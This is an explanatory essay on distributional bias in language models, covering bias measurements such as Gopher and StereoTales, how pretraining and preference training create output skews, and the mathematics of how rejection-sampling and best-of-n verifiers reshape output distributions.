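# Distributional Bias in Language Models and the Limits of External Verification

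## What distributional bias is

Distributional bias is a systematic skew in a language model's outputs that appears across many of them but may not be visible in any single one. For example, if a model writes a thousand stories about surgeons and 950 of the surgeons are men, the pattern suggests a skew, but a reader who sees only one of the stories cannot detect it.

People can address such a skew by changing the model or by controlling its outputs. The *generator* is the language model whose outputs need checking. A *verifier* is anything outside the generator that accepts, rejects or ranks its outputs, such as a classifier, a second model, a fact-checker, a test suite for code, a proof checker or a person. *External verification* means using a verifier to control outputs without changing the generator. *Debiasing* means changing the generator's data, training or internal representations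 so that it stops producing the skew. A verifier's *acceptance rate* is the share of the generator's outputs that it accepts, and a *false acceptance* is a bad output that it accepts.

Both approaches start from what a language model computes. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

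P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

After "The surgeon picked up", a model might give "his" a probability of 0.5 and "her" a probability of 0.2 (invented figures). Running the prompt once produces only one pronoun, but running it a thousand times shows approximately the ratio between them. Each answer is one draw from a very large set of possible answers, and the model defines the probability of each. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) describes a language model as a probability distribution over text, built to approximate the distribution of text people write.

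### The Gopher measurements

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021), the DeepMind paper that introduced the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, defines distributional biases as those that are "not apparent in a single sample, but emerge over many samples". Its example is the sentence "The woman is a nurse", which is harmless on its own. But a model that disproportionately associates women with certain occupations is biased, even if every sentence it writes is just as harmless.

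They measured the bias in three ways, at every model size, partly to see whether bigger models would grow out of it.

For gender and occupation, they fed the models prompts such as "The carpenter was a", with 76 different occupations. They then compared the probability of female words coming next (girl, wife, lady) with the probability of male ones (boy, husband, gentleman):

B(occupation) = log [ P(female words | prompt) / P(male words | prompt) ]

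A score of zero means even odds, a positive score leans female and a negative score leans male. The researchers took the odds directly from the model, without sampling. To get one figure per model, they averaged the absolute values so that positive and negative scores would not cancel out. In Gopher, about a third of the occupations leaned female, by 0.52 on average, and the rest leaned male, by 0.74. If the logarithm is natural, those averages correspond to odds of roughly 1.7 to 1 and 2.1 to 1. Carpenter and sheriff were among the most male, and dietitian and receptionist among the most female. Doctor, scientist and hairdresser were close to even.

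The exact numbers are unreliable because they depend on the prompt and on which words are counted. Bias fell slightly as the models grew when the prompt used "was", but not when it used "is". Counting only the words "male" and "female" made the bias look much smaller. Across these choices, Rae and colleagues found no consistent link between size and bias. In a related test, the models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. Accuracy rose from 53% in the smallest model to 71% in the largest, but the models still did considerably worse on sentences whose right answer went against the stereotype.

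The sentiment test did use sampling. The researchers filled templates such as "The … person could" with different religions, races, countries and occupations, drew 100 continuations of each prompt, and used a classifier to score them from negative to positive. The country scores formed two clusters, and every Middle Eastern country tested was in the lower one. Typical words were "flee" and "escape" in continuations about Syria, and "see" and "eat" in those about Iceland. Both "White" and "Black" scored low compared with templates that mentioned no race. The researchers attribute this to English text mostly leaving whiteness unstated and naming it when the subject is racism. Again, there was no clear trend with model size.

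The last test compared dialects using perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Every model had higher perplexity on tweets in African American-aligned English than on tweets in White-aligned English. Perplexity fell at about the same rate for both as models got larger, and the gap remained.

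The dialect test reveals a different kind of bias from the gender and sentiment tests. Those two detect skewed associations, where the model links a group with certain jobs, traits or moods more than it should. The dialect test detects thin coverage, where the model handles some people's writing, or some subject, less well because its training data contained less of it. A model could describe speakers of a dialect fairly and still misinterpret their messages. Rae and colleagues connect skewed associations with harm to how people see a group, and thin coverage with worse service for its members.

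### Skewed compared with what?

"More than it should" hides a choice. For a group g and a prompt c, the skew is

skew(g, c) = p(g | c) − r(g | c)

where p is the share of the model's outputs that feature the group and r is the share that somebody thinks is right. The spread of shares that r comes from is the *reference distribution*. Estimating p is a matter of drawing enough outputs. Almost all the disagreement is about r.

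In an invented example, a model writes 100 stories about a nurse, and the nurse is a woman in 70 of them. Women make up 85% of nurses in the country in question, and the prompt sets the story on a ward with 21 female and 9 male nurses.

| Reference distribution | Expected share of women | Skew | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | +20 points | Too many women |
| Population shares | 85% | −15 points | Too few women |
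| Shares the prompt implies | 70% | 0 | No skew |

These are the same 100 stories each time. (With only 100, chance alone could move the 70% by about nine points either way, so the "no skew" in the last row is softer than it looks.)

Data can't determine which row to use, and an accurate population share can still be a bad target. Resnik illustrates this with three statements that are statistically true in present-day America: a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. It is fine to use the first two to make guesses about people, but not to assume at a party that the woman in the dress is more likely to be a nurse than the man in the suit, even if the odds support it. He argues that calling a bias harmful is a judgement about which information it is acceptable to use, and that the statistics of text don't contain that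 judgement.

Equal shares can also be a bad target. Rae and colleagues worried that forcing equal sentiment across countries might erase historical and political context. For example, a model that wrote about Syria as positively as about Iceland would leave out some of that context.

Researchers choose different standards for measuring bias, and their main findings differ accordingly. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) uses equal shares as the standard for stories about 25 occupations. It reports a gender gap of only about 2% but gaps above 10% for ethnicity. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compares the share of men in stories by ten models about 106 occupations with US labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. All ten models wrote too few men by either standard. At least 80% of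 the stories had a female character in 35 occupations, and a male character in only 5. The old view that models make every important character a man is therefore out of date, at least in this respect.

The result also depends on what is counted. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) counts gendered cues in stories instead of characters and finds the opposite imbalance, 0.61 male to 0.39 female. These results are compatible because they measure different things that are all called gender bias.

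### Stereotype bias and deviation bias

Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) compared the same outputs with two references in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*. They asked four models for 200-word descriptions of people, choosing models they considered their companies' flagships as of August 2024. Some prompts named a group ("a Hispanic man"), and others gave only a first name that suggested one ("Juan"). Each description had to end with a list of attributes such as religion and politics.

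Their stereotype score compares groups with one another, which implies that an ideal model would treat all groups alike. For each of gender, ethnicity and age, it takes the largest distance between any two groups' distributions, and then averages the three. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Their deviation score compares the outputs with US survey figures. It is the fraction of comparisons in which the model's share differs from the real one by more than chance would explain.

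A model can do well on one of the two scores and badly on the other. When gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given only first names, it labeled 99.8% of the men and 100% of the women liberal. Its stereotype score for politics was 0.007, close to perfect, because it gave nearly everyone the same politics. Its deviation score was 0.889, because Americans are not all liberals. Resnik offers a first-pass definition under which an entity is more biased the less its output depends on its input. Under that definition, this result would count as extreme bias.

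The pattern was reversed for religion. When the prompt named an ethnicity, the same model assigned Buddhism to 98% of Asian people and Christianity to every White, Black and Hispanic person. These assignments gave a stereotype score of 0.687 and a deviation score of only 0.292.

I'd be wary of that last number, because the score depends partly on how many descriptions the researchers collected. With 50 descriptions per group, the test can't distinguish a total absence of Hindus from a true share of 1%, but with 500 the same zero counted as a significant deviation. Some of the oddest results may also come from the set-up. The models described between 72% and 82% of people with "White" names as Jewish, but the researchers had picked those names from New York City births for being the most ethnically specific. When the prompt used the word "White" instead, gpt-4o-mini described nobody as Jewish.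 Wang and colleagues also note that listing the permitted answers in the prompt may have led models to choose options they would otherwise rarely choose. That could partly explain why gpt-4o-mini described 93% of the people with men's names as gay or bisexual.

They are also careful to call the US figures a description and not a goal, since real shares may themselves reflect inequity.

### StereoTales

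The largest recent measurement, *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models and more languages. It collected about 650,000 short stories in ten languages from 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each prompt gave the main character one of 79 attribute values, such as "Jewish" or "low income", and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model had to fill in the rest. Three language models, two of which had also written stories, then recorded each main character's age, religion, income, job and so on.

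The measure was lift:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

If 10% of all characters work in finance but 25% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 2.5 (invented figures again). The researchers kept pairs that passed a significance test and had a lift of at least 2. That left 1,580 distinct associations, which 247 people in the UK rated for harm. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

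MiniMax M2.5 had the fewest harmful associations, with 20, and Gemini 3 Flash had the most, with 45. Every model also had about 200 that raters considered benign. All 23 models steered non-binary characters into the arts, but only 3 steered women into administrative jobs. When the prompt fixed a job in business, finance or law, 12 of the 23 made the character Jewish at least twice as often as their baseline. Raters judged the link between low income and basic education, which appeared in all 23 models, to be both harmful and true to life. They judged the link between Jewish people and finance to be harmful and not true to life. Matching population shares would therefore remove some harmful associations but not others.

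Lift uses yet another reference distribution, the model's own average, so it is good at detecting differences between groups but misses a lean that all groups share. If a model made every character liberal, the lift for liberals would be exactly 1 in every group. An attribute that already appears in more than half of a model's stories also can't reach a lift of 2. The raters were all in one country and about 90% White, so they probably missed stereotypes that are obvious elsewhere, which would also make the counts too low. However, the prompt explicitly asked for details of the character's background, and ordinary requests for a story may bring out fewer of these associations.

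Around half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. For example, English prompts tended to produce descriptions of poorly educated Latin American immigrants. The association of administrative work with women, however, appeared in all ten. A model that looks acceptable in English may therefore have quite different problems in Hindi.

Bigger and better models were no less biased, much as with Gopher five years earlier. Le Jeune and colleagues found no detectable difference by size, and a weak tendency for models that users rank higher to have more harmful associations. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions. Doing well on such questions evidently doesn't carry over to the choices a model makes when it invents a character freely.

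Forbidding stereotypes in the prompt tended to reduce the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

The models also resemble one another more than one might expect, given that they come from ten competing companies. Between a fifth and a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that this is because developers share data and training methods.

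## How training produces the skew

A language model usually goes through two kinds of training, and each can produce a skew in a different way. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. During *preference training*, developers adjust it towards answers that people like.

### Pretraining

At each step of pretraining, the training software computes the *cross-entropy loss*, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty.

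Suppose that the words "The nurse said that" occur 100 times in the training text, and that "she" follows 80 times and "he" 20 times (invented figures). If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" the rest, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to "she" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 |

The loss is lowest at exactly 0.8. A model that treated the two pronouns equally or exaggerated the association would have a higher loss, and further training would move it back towards 0.8.

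The 80% describes sentences in the training text rather than hospitals. That text includes old novels and jokes as well as staffing figures, and training applies the same loss to sentences from all of them.

Real models compress what they read instead of keeping a table of counts like this one. Resnik points out that compression lets them connect words that never occur together. His example is *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae. Few texts mention both, but texts about each tend to contain the word "outnumbered", so a model can learn that they have something in common. A model can link a group of people to a trait in the same way, through long chains of other words. That makes the source of a skew hard to find, because there may be no particular sentences to delete.

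### Departures from the data

A model that matched its training text perfectly would reproduce the skew in that text. Real models match it imperfectly, and sometimes they reverse an association.

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, looked for such reversals in ClinicalBERT, an older model that fills in missing words in medical notes. Its developers trained it on notes from a single hospital, so Soetan could compare its predictions with those notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "White male", and recorded the probability the model gave to words like "agitated", "refused" and "agreed". For each word, Soetan tested whether the model's difference between a group and White men went in the same direction as the difference in the notes.

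Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 (65.6%) went in the opposite direction from the patients' notes. For Black patients, 12 of 15 did. For example, "refused" appears about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes (15.4 versus 7.8 times per 10,000 words), but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. "Requested" is also more common in Black patients' notes, but the model made it less likely for Black men and Black women.

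The evidence is too weak to support Soetan's conclusion that most of this bias comes from the model and not from the data, and that rebalancing the data probably wouldn't fix it. The comparison uses only the direction of each difference, so "agitated" counts as a contradiction for Black patients even though its rates in the notes are nearly equal (4.6 and 4.4). The rates for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests a sample of only about 2,100 words, so a rate of zero means very little. The tables also list 17 significant findings, not 32.

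There is another problem with blaming the model. ClinicalBERT was built from BERT, a general model already trained on ordinary text, so an association that contradicts the hospital notes may still reproduce one in BERT's training text. The word counts also cover all the notes about a group, whereas the model was predicting words in particular sentences. The audit supports only the more modest conclusion that knowing the word frequencies in a model's latest training data isn't enough to predict its skew, or even the direction of the skew.

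One general reason models miss their targets is that some distributions are harder to learn than others. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that a model learns the probabilities less accurately when many different words could come next. For example, the probabilities are harder to learn after "She works as a", which has hundreds of likely continuations, than after "The capital of France is", which has one.

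They start with a simplified model in which k words are equally likely to follow a given context, and find four causes:

- **Storage.** The number of contexts that the model's last layer can store is proportional to 1/k. A context with ten possible continuations takes up about as much room as ten contexts with one each.
- **Vector size.** A model turns each context into a list of numbers before predicting the next word. To represent every possible set of k continuations exactly, that list needs at least 2k numbers.
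- **Speed.** Early in training, the error falls at a rate proportional to 1/k. Later, at any given point in training, it is roughly proportional to k.
- **Noise.** The model sees one next word at a time and never the full distribution. In the simplified model this leaves an error of (k − 1)/4k that more training doesn't remove. It is zero when k is 1.

To check this on a real network, Zucchet and colleagues trained a small one on artificial text whose true probabilities they knew. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the more ambiguous ones had larger errors. More parameters and longer training reduced errors across all contexts. Longer vectors and training on the full distribution instead of single words helped mainly with the ambiguous ones.

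They found the same pattern in OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, but that test is less reliable because nobody knows the true distribution of natural text. They used the predictions of a larger OLMo-2 model in its place, and that model makes errors of its own. They expect the problem to shrink in bigger models but never disappear.

None of these tests looked at demographic groups, but a character's job, religion or home town is a choice with many plausible answers, so models probably learn those probabilities relatively badly. In the artificial task, the network gave some probability to words that should never have come next, which made its predictions too spread out. The curse of ambiguity therefore doesn't explain why finished models often have the opposite fault, giving nearly everyone the same politics or repeating the same joke.

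### Preference training

Preference training is a more likely source of the skew. In the standard version, people choose which of two answers they prefer. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They also penalize the language model for moving too far from its pretrained state, because otherwise it can drift into gibberish that scores well.

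*Verbalized Sampling*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, traces the narrowing to the people doing the rating. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to read. If raters do too, they will favor typical answers even when unusual ones are equally good. The paper calls this *typicality bias*, and writes the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

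r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref is the probability the pretrained model assigns to it, and α is how strongly the raters prefer typical answers.

To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from one pretrained model and 0.65 using those from another. Some of this tendency may be a reasonable preference for better writing, since one of two equally correct answers can be clearer.

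The effect on the language model follows from the mathematics of the training objective. For two answers a and b, the best possible result of training satisfies

π(a) / π(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)]^γ × exp[(r_true(a) − r_true(b)) / β], with γ = 1 + α/β

where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the pretrained state. If the answers are equally good, the exponential term is 1 and only the first term matters. Take the nurse example again, where the pretrained model favors women by 4 to 1. With γ = 2 the ratio becomes 16 to 1, or 94% women. With γ = 3 it becomes 64 to 1, or 98%.

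A better reward model doesn't help, because a perfect one would predict the raters' choices perfectly, including their taste for the typical.

(The example treats "woman" and "man" as the only two possible answers. In practice the sharpening acts on whole texts, so it favors whichever group appears in the most typical story. That is usually, but not necessarily, the group that was already more common. The estimates of α also come from average probabilities per token, so it would be a mistake to put 0.57 straight into the formula.)

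Even if α in the formula is zero, meaning that raters have no preference for typical text, the ratio is still 4 to 1. A rater who reads one or two stories about nurses has no reason to mark either down because the nurse is a woman, so the ratings contain no information about the skew that training could use to correct it.

If raters do slightly prefer certain characters in a story, the exponential term can overcorrect the pretrained model's skew. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the pretrained model writes four male engineers for every female one, and raters prefer stories about female engineers by 0.15 points. With β at 0.05, the exponential term is about 20, so the finished model writes about five female engineers for every male one. Something like this could explain why recent models put so many women in their stories, although developers may also have aimed for that directly.

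There is some evidence that this stage adds skews that weren't in the text. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers with people's and finds that the models lean towards benevolence. Changing the language of the prompt changed the size of the lean but never its direction. When the researchers asked three models to play antisocial, self-interested characters, none could do it fully. This lean is a distortion if someone is using the model to simulate how people would behave.

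According to Resnik, preference training replaces biases from an enormous number of writers with biases from a much smaller number of raters, and nobody has characterized either set very well.

The narrowing seems partly reversible. *Verbalized Sampling* found that asking models for several answers and the probability of each, instead of a single answer, increased the diversity of their creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. So at least some of the variety from pretraining remains in the model after preference training.

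### Sampling

With the usual settings, the random draw that picks each word follows the model's probabilities, so any skew in the outputs comes from those probabilities.

A model's output frequencies can be wrong even when the prompt specifies the right distribution. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for random numbers from 15 standard probability distributions. They tested each model both in batch, with 1,000 numbers in one response, and independently, with 1,000 separate requests for one number each. A model passed on a distribution if a statistical test detected no difference between its numbers and random draws from that distribution.

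In the batch version, the best model passed on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7% (one of 15). In the independent version, ten of the 11 models passed on none, and the other passed on one. Zhao and colleagues think batches go better because the model can use the numbers it has already written to adjust the later ones. With separate requests it can't, so its probabilities must have the right spread from the start. Most real use is like the independent version, in that thousands of people each ask for one story and the model writes each story without access to the rest.

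A model can fail such a test even if its errors are quite small, because 1,000 numbers are enough to detect them. The errors were large in a more practical task, where Zhao and colleagues asked six of the models for 1,000 descriptions of a person wearing a coat, one at a time, and put target shares for gender, ethnicity and coat color in the prompt.

| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Men, GPT-4o | 49.5% | 75.0% |
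| Men, Llama 4 Scout | 49.5% | 2.8% |
| Hispanic people, GPT-4o | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian people, GPT-4o | 6.5% | 33.5% |
| Green coats, Llama 3.3 | 14.3% | 96% |

The green coats are a useful comparison because no social stereotype explains them. Green isn't obviously the most typical coat color either, so typicality bias probably isn't the whole explanation. The experiment used finished models, so it can't show which stage of training was responsible. A model that can run code could avoid the problem by calling a random number generator, which is already common practice when the numbers matter.

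Another possible fix, when a model's stories about some group are too much alike, is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that evens out the probabilities so that unlikely words come up more often. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that this would help.

*Homogeneity bias* means portraying the members of one group as more alike than the members of another. Lee and Jeon had six models write 30-word stories about Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and measured how similar the stories within each group were. Stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people in five of the six models. Stories about women were more alike than stories about men, also in five of the six models.

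They then measured the models' uncertainty about each word as the entropy of the 20 most likely options. If the models had simply been more certain about each word when writing about some groups, the entropy would have been lower for those groups. For gender, there was no significant difference in any model. For race, three models showed no difference, and the direction of the difference varied among the other three.

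A model can be equally unsure of its next word in two stories while choosing between plots in one and synonyms in the other. Raising the temperature would add variety to both without closing the gap between them, and Lee did find in earlier work that the bias persisted when he changed the temperature. Lee and Jeon suspect the training data or the model's internal representations because they ruled out other explanations, but they didn't test either one. Their stories were also very short, which left little room for the plots to differ.

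### Is harmful bias inevitable?

Resnik argues that bias is unavoidable, at least in language models as developers build them now, because the statistics of text don't show which regularities are acceptable to use. The loss rewards a model for learning that nurses are usually called "she" just as it rewards learning that they work in hospitals, so the model learns both and stores them in the same web of indirect associations.

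He argues that later training can't cleanly remove the harmful part because developers have to keep the model close to its pretrained state to protect everything useful in it. He compares the effort to squeezing a balloon and cites research in which racial prejudice about dialect persisted in models whose explicit statements about Black people had become positive.

In the comments on Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended*, a 2024 blog post about a draft of Resnik's paper, Philip Taylor argued that if the numbers support an assumption, making it can't be inappropriate. Resnik replied that even if members of some protected group did default on loans more often, a bank couldn't refuse an applicant for that reason alone. It would be using the probability of default given the group and ignoring the applicant's other properties. That seems right, but it shows only that some accurate regularities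 are harmful to use, not that a model can't identify them.

The more serious objection is that models could also learn from text which assumptions people object to. Besides sentences in which nurses are women, people write complaints from women surgeons whom patients mistake for nurses, guidance for hiring managers, and arguments about stereotypes. To predict that text well, a model has to learn what people object to. Resnik discusses this objection and concedes that he has no proof against it. He adds that asking a model about stereotypes wouldn't settle the matter, because a model can give the right answers and still be biased.

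Models can often identify harmful associations. Le Jeune and colleagues had the 23 models in their study rate the same associations as their human raters, and the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.62. The models rated associations involving gender as slightly more harmful than people did, and those involving income, education and religion as less harmful. Yet all 23 models had produced harmful associations in their own stories. Some of the topics where the models most underestimated harm, such as income and education, were also among those where they produced the most harmful associations.

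There is also evidence from inside models, the kind Resnik asks for. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting at most one in 100,000 of a model's parameters to zero greatly reduced its ability to answer dangerous requests. Most of its other abilities survived, including its ability to recognize such requests and explain the risks, so harmful and useful behavior can sometimes be separated. However, the separation was much clearer in models that had been through safety training than in models with pretraining alone. The study also concerned harms such as malware and hate speech, and a skew in who is portrayed as a surgeon may well be harder to isolate.

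*WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a test of 13 models on Dutch stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, gives Resnik some support. The strength of the models' preference for a stereotype had almost no relation to how harmful people considered it, with correlations below 0.12 in every model.

The claim that models have no basis for telling harmful regularities from useful ones is therefore probably too strong, but Resnik's argument doesn't depend on it. A model can learn that people object to the assumption that a nurse is a woman, and this will help it predict a complaint about sexism. But it won't change how often "she" follows "The nurse said that" in the training text, so the loss there is still lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 80%. "Inevitable" is also too strong, since that number depends on the text. Resnik limits his claim to models pretrained on huge, mostly unselected collections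 of writing. If a developer chose text in which "he" and "she" followed those words equally often, minimizing the same loss would bring the probability to 50%.

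## What a verifier does to the output distribution

The simplest way to use a verifier is *rejection sampling*, which draws outputs from the generator until the verifier accepts one. The verifier determines which outputs are kept but doesn't change the generator, so every new draw comes from the same skewed probabilities.

Let p(y) be the probability that the generator produces the output y, and v(y) the probability that the verifier accepts it. (If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, v(y) is either 0 or 1.) On any one draw, the chance that y comes up and passes is p(y)v(y). Adding this up over all possible outputs gives the acceptance rate:

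a = Σ p(y)v(y)

The output y can pass on the first draw, on the second after one rejection, on the third after two, and so on:

q(y) = p(y)v(y) × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …] = p(y)v(y) / a

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) derives the same formula for a toxicity filter. Each accepted output takes 1/a draws on average.

For two outputs, the a cancels:

q(y₁) / q(y₂) = [p(y₁) / p(y₂)] × [v(y₁) / v(y₂)]

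If the verifier is equally likely to accept both outputs, the last factor is 1 and the odds between them do not change. For example, if a harmless story about a male surgeon is nine times as likely as one about a female surgeon before filtering, it is still nine times as likely afterward.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) defines a good method as one that enforces the constraint and preserves the relative probabilities of all outputs that satisfy it. People usually want this. Someone who filters out code with syntax errors, for example, doesn't want the filter to change what the remaining code does. But such a method also preserves any skew among the acceptable outputs.

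### A filter on surgeon stories

Suppose that a model writes 10,000 stories about surgeons, and that 90% feature men and 10% feature women. An overtly sexist line appears in 5% of the stories about men and 20% of the stories about women. A filter catches 90% of those lines and never rejects a harmless story. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories written | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
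| With a sexist line | 450 | 200 | 650 |
| Rejected | 405 | 180 | 585 |
| Accepted | 8,595 | 820 | 9,415 |
| Accepted with a sexist line | 45 | 20 | 65 |

The filter reduces overt cases from 6.5% of the stories to about 0.7%. But it also reduces the share of stories about women from 10% to about 8.7%, because it rejects 18% of those stories and only 4.5% of the stories about men.

A better filter would slightly lower women's share of the stories. If it caught every sexist line, 8,550 stories about men and 800 about women would remain. Women's share would then be 8.6%, the same as their share of the harmless stories before filtering.

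The direction of the change depends on which kind of story contains sexist lines more often. If they were equally common in both, women's share would stay at 10%, and if they were more common in stories about men, it would rise. To make the shares equal, the verifier would have to accept stories about women at nine times the rate of stories about men. That requires a test designed to correct the outputs towards a chosen distribution, not just a test for sexist lines.

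The effect also depends on what happens after a rejection. The example assumes that the prompt just says "surgeon", so a new draw can replace a woman with a man. If 1,000 of the 10,000 users had asked for a female surgeon, redrawing would eventually give each of them one, and women's share would stay at 10%. If the service withheld rejected stories instead, women's share would again be 8.7%, and 18% of those 1,000 users would get no story.

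### How far selection can move a distribution

Since v(y) is at most 1 in the formula for q, a filter can make an output at most 1/a times as likely as before. The surgeon filter has an acceptance rate of 0.9415, so it can't make any kind of story more than about 6% more common. No filter with that acceptance rate could raise women's share above 10.6%, whatever it tested for.

Because of the same limit, a filter has to reject at least 80% of the model's outputs to raise a group's share from 10% to 50%. Each accepted story therefore takes at least five draws on average.

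*Best-of-n* sampling uses scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The generator writes n outputs, and the software keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. An output y can be kept only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n × p(y), where p(y) is its probability in a single draw. So best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw.

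For the exact probability, let F(y) be the chance that a random draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two different outputs have the same score, the best of n draws is y when all n score no higher than y but not all of them score lower:

q(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) splits it into p(y), a factor that is at most 1, and a factor that is at most n, which gives the same cap of n·p(y).

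The cap is asymmetric because best-of-n can lower an output's probability by a much larger factor than it can raise it. The lowest-scoring output wins only if all n samples produce it, so its probability falls from p to pⁿ. In the surgeon stories with n = 4, a verifier that always scored female surgeons higher would raise their share from 10% to 34%, while one that always scored male surgeons higher would cut the female share to 0.01%.

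The effect of even a slight preference grows with n, the number of drafts the verifier chooses from. Suppose that 10% of a model's stories are about women, and that the verifier's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 for stories about men and from 0 to 90 for stories about women. Women's share of the selected stories is 7.5% with the best of 4 and 2.4% with the best of 16. If gender had no effect on the scores, the share would stay at 10% for every n. As n grows, the mix of selected stories approaches the mix at the top of the scoring range, which in this example contains only stories about men. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the general result for correct and incorrect answers, but it holds for any two groups.

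### Measuring the total change

Researchers usually measure how far selection has moved a distribution with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

The KL divergence between the output distributions after and before selection is the average, over outputs sampled after selection, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. It is 0 if selection changes nothing, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if selection removes outputs that held half the total probability and doubles the probability of each remaining output.

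A filter with fixed yes-or-no verdicts that accepts a fraction a of outputs makes each surviving output 1/a times as likely, so the filtered distribution's divergence from the original is exactly −ln a. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that no other distribution that satisfies the constraint is closer to the original. Because the change is this small, filtering helps preserve the model's abilities but is a poor way to correct a skew that the filter doesn't test for.

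For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived from each output's score percentile u, which lies between 0 and 1. For a random draw, u is uniformly distributed. For the best of n draws, it has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u over the best draws. The average of ln u over those draws is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

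Many papers had used this expression as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the verifier prefers one of them. As n grows, the preferred output is almost always selected and the true divergence approaches 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The derivation above assumes that u is continuous, which is false when the same output can be drawn repeatedly. Identical draws are very rare with whole stories, so the formula is nearly exact unless n is enormous.

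For best-of-n sampling, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives a KL divergence from the model's original distribution of 0.64 nats when n = 4, about the same as a filter that rejects 47% of outputs. When n = 16, it gives 1.84 nats, the same as a filter that rejects 84%.

A filter can change a skew substantially even when the divergence is small. A filter that rejected every story about a female surgeon would still keep 90% of the stories, so its divergence would be −ln 0.9, or about 0.11.

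The average loss per token, which pretraining minimizes, can be even less informative. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* proves that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token on a document of m tokens by more than −(ln ε)/m. If a filter accepted a story about a woman only once in 100 million tries, the loss per token on a 1,000-token story would rise by less than 0.02, because the increase for the whole document is averaged over its tokens. Measuring a filter's effect on women's share therefore requires counting the women in the output.

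### What the generator never writes

If p(y) is zero, q(y) is also zero under both filtering and best-of-n, because a verifier can't select an output that the generator doesn't produce.

Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities cause almost the same problem. In the coat experiment by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o described no Hispanic people in 1,000 tries, although the prompt asked for 20%. That result is consistent with a true share of up to about 0.3%. To raise 0.3% to 20%, a filter would have to reject at least 98.5% of the descriptions, or about 66 for every one it kept.

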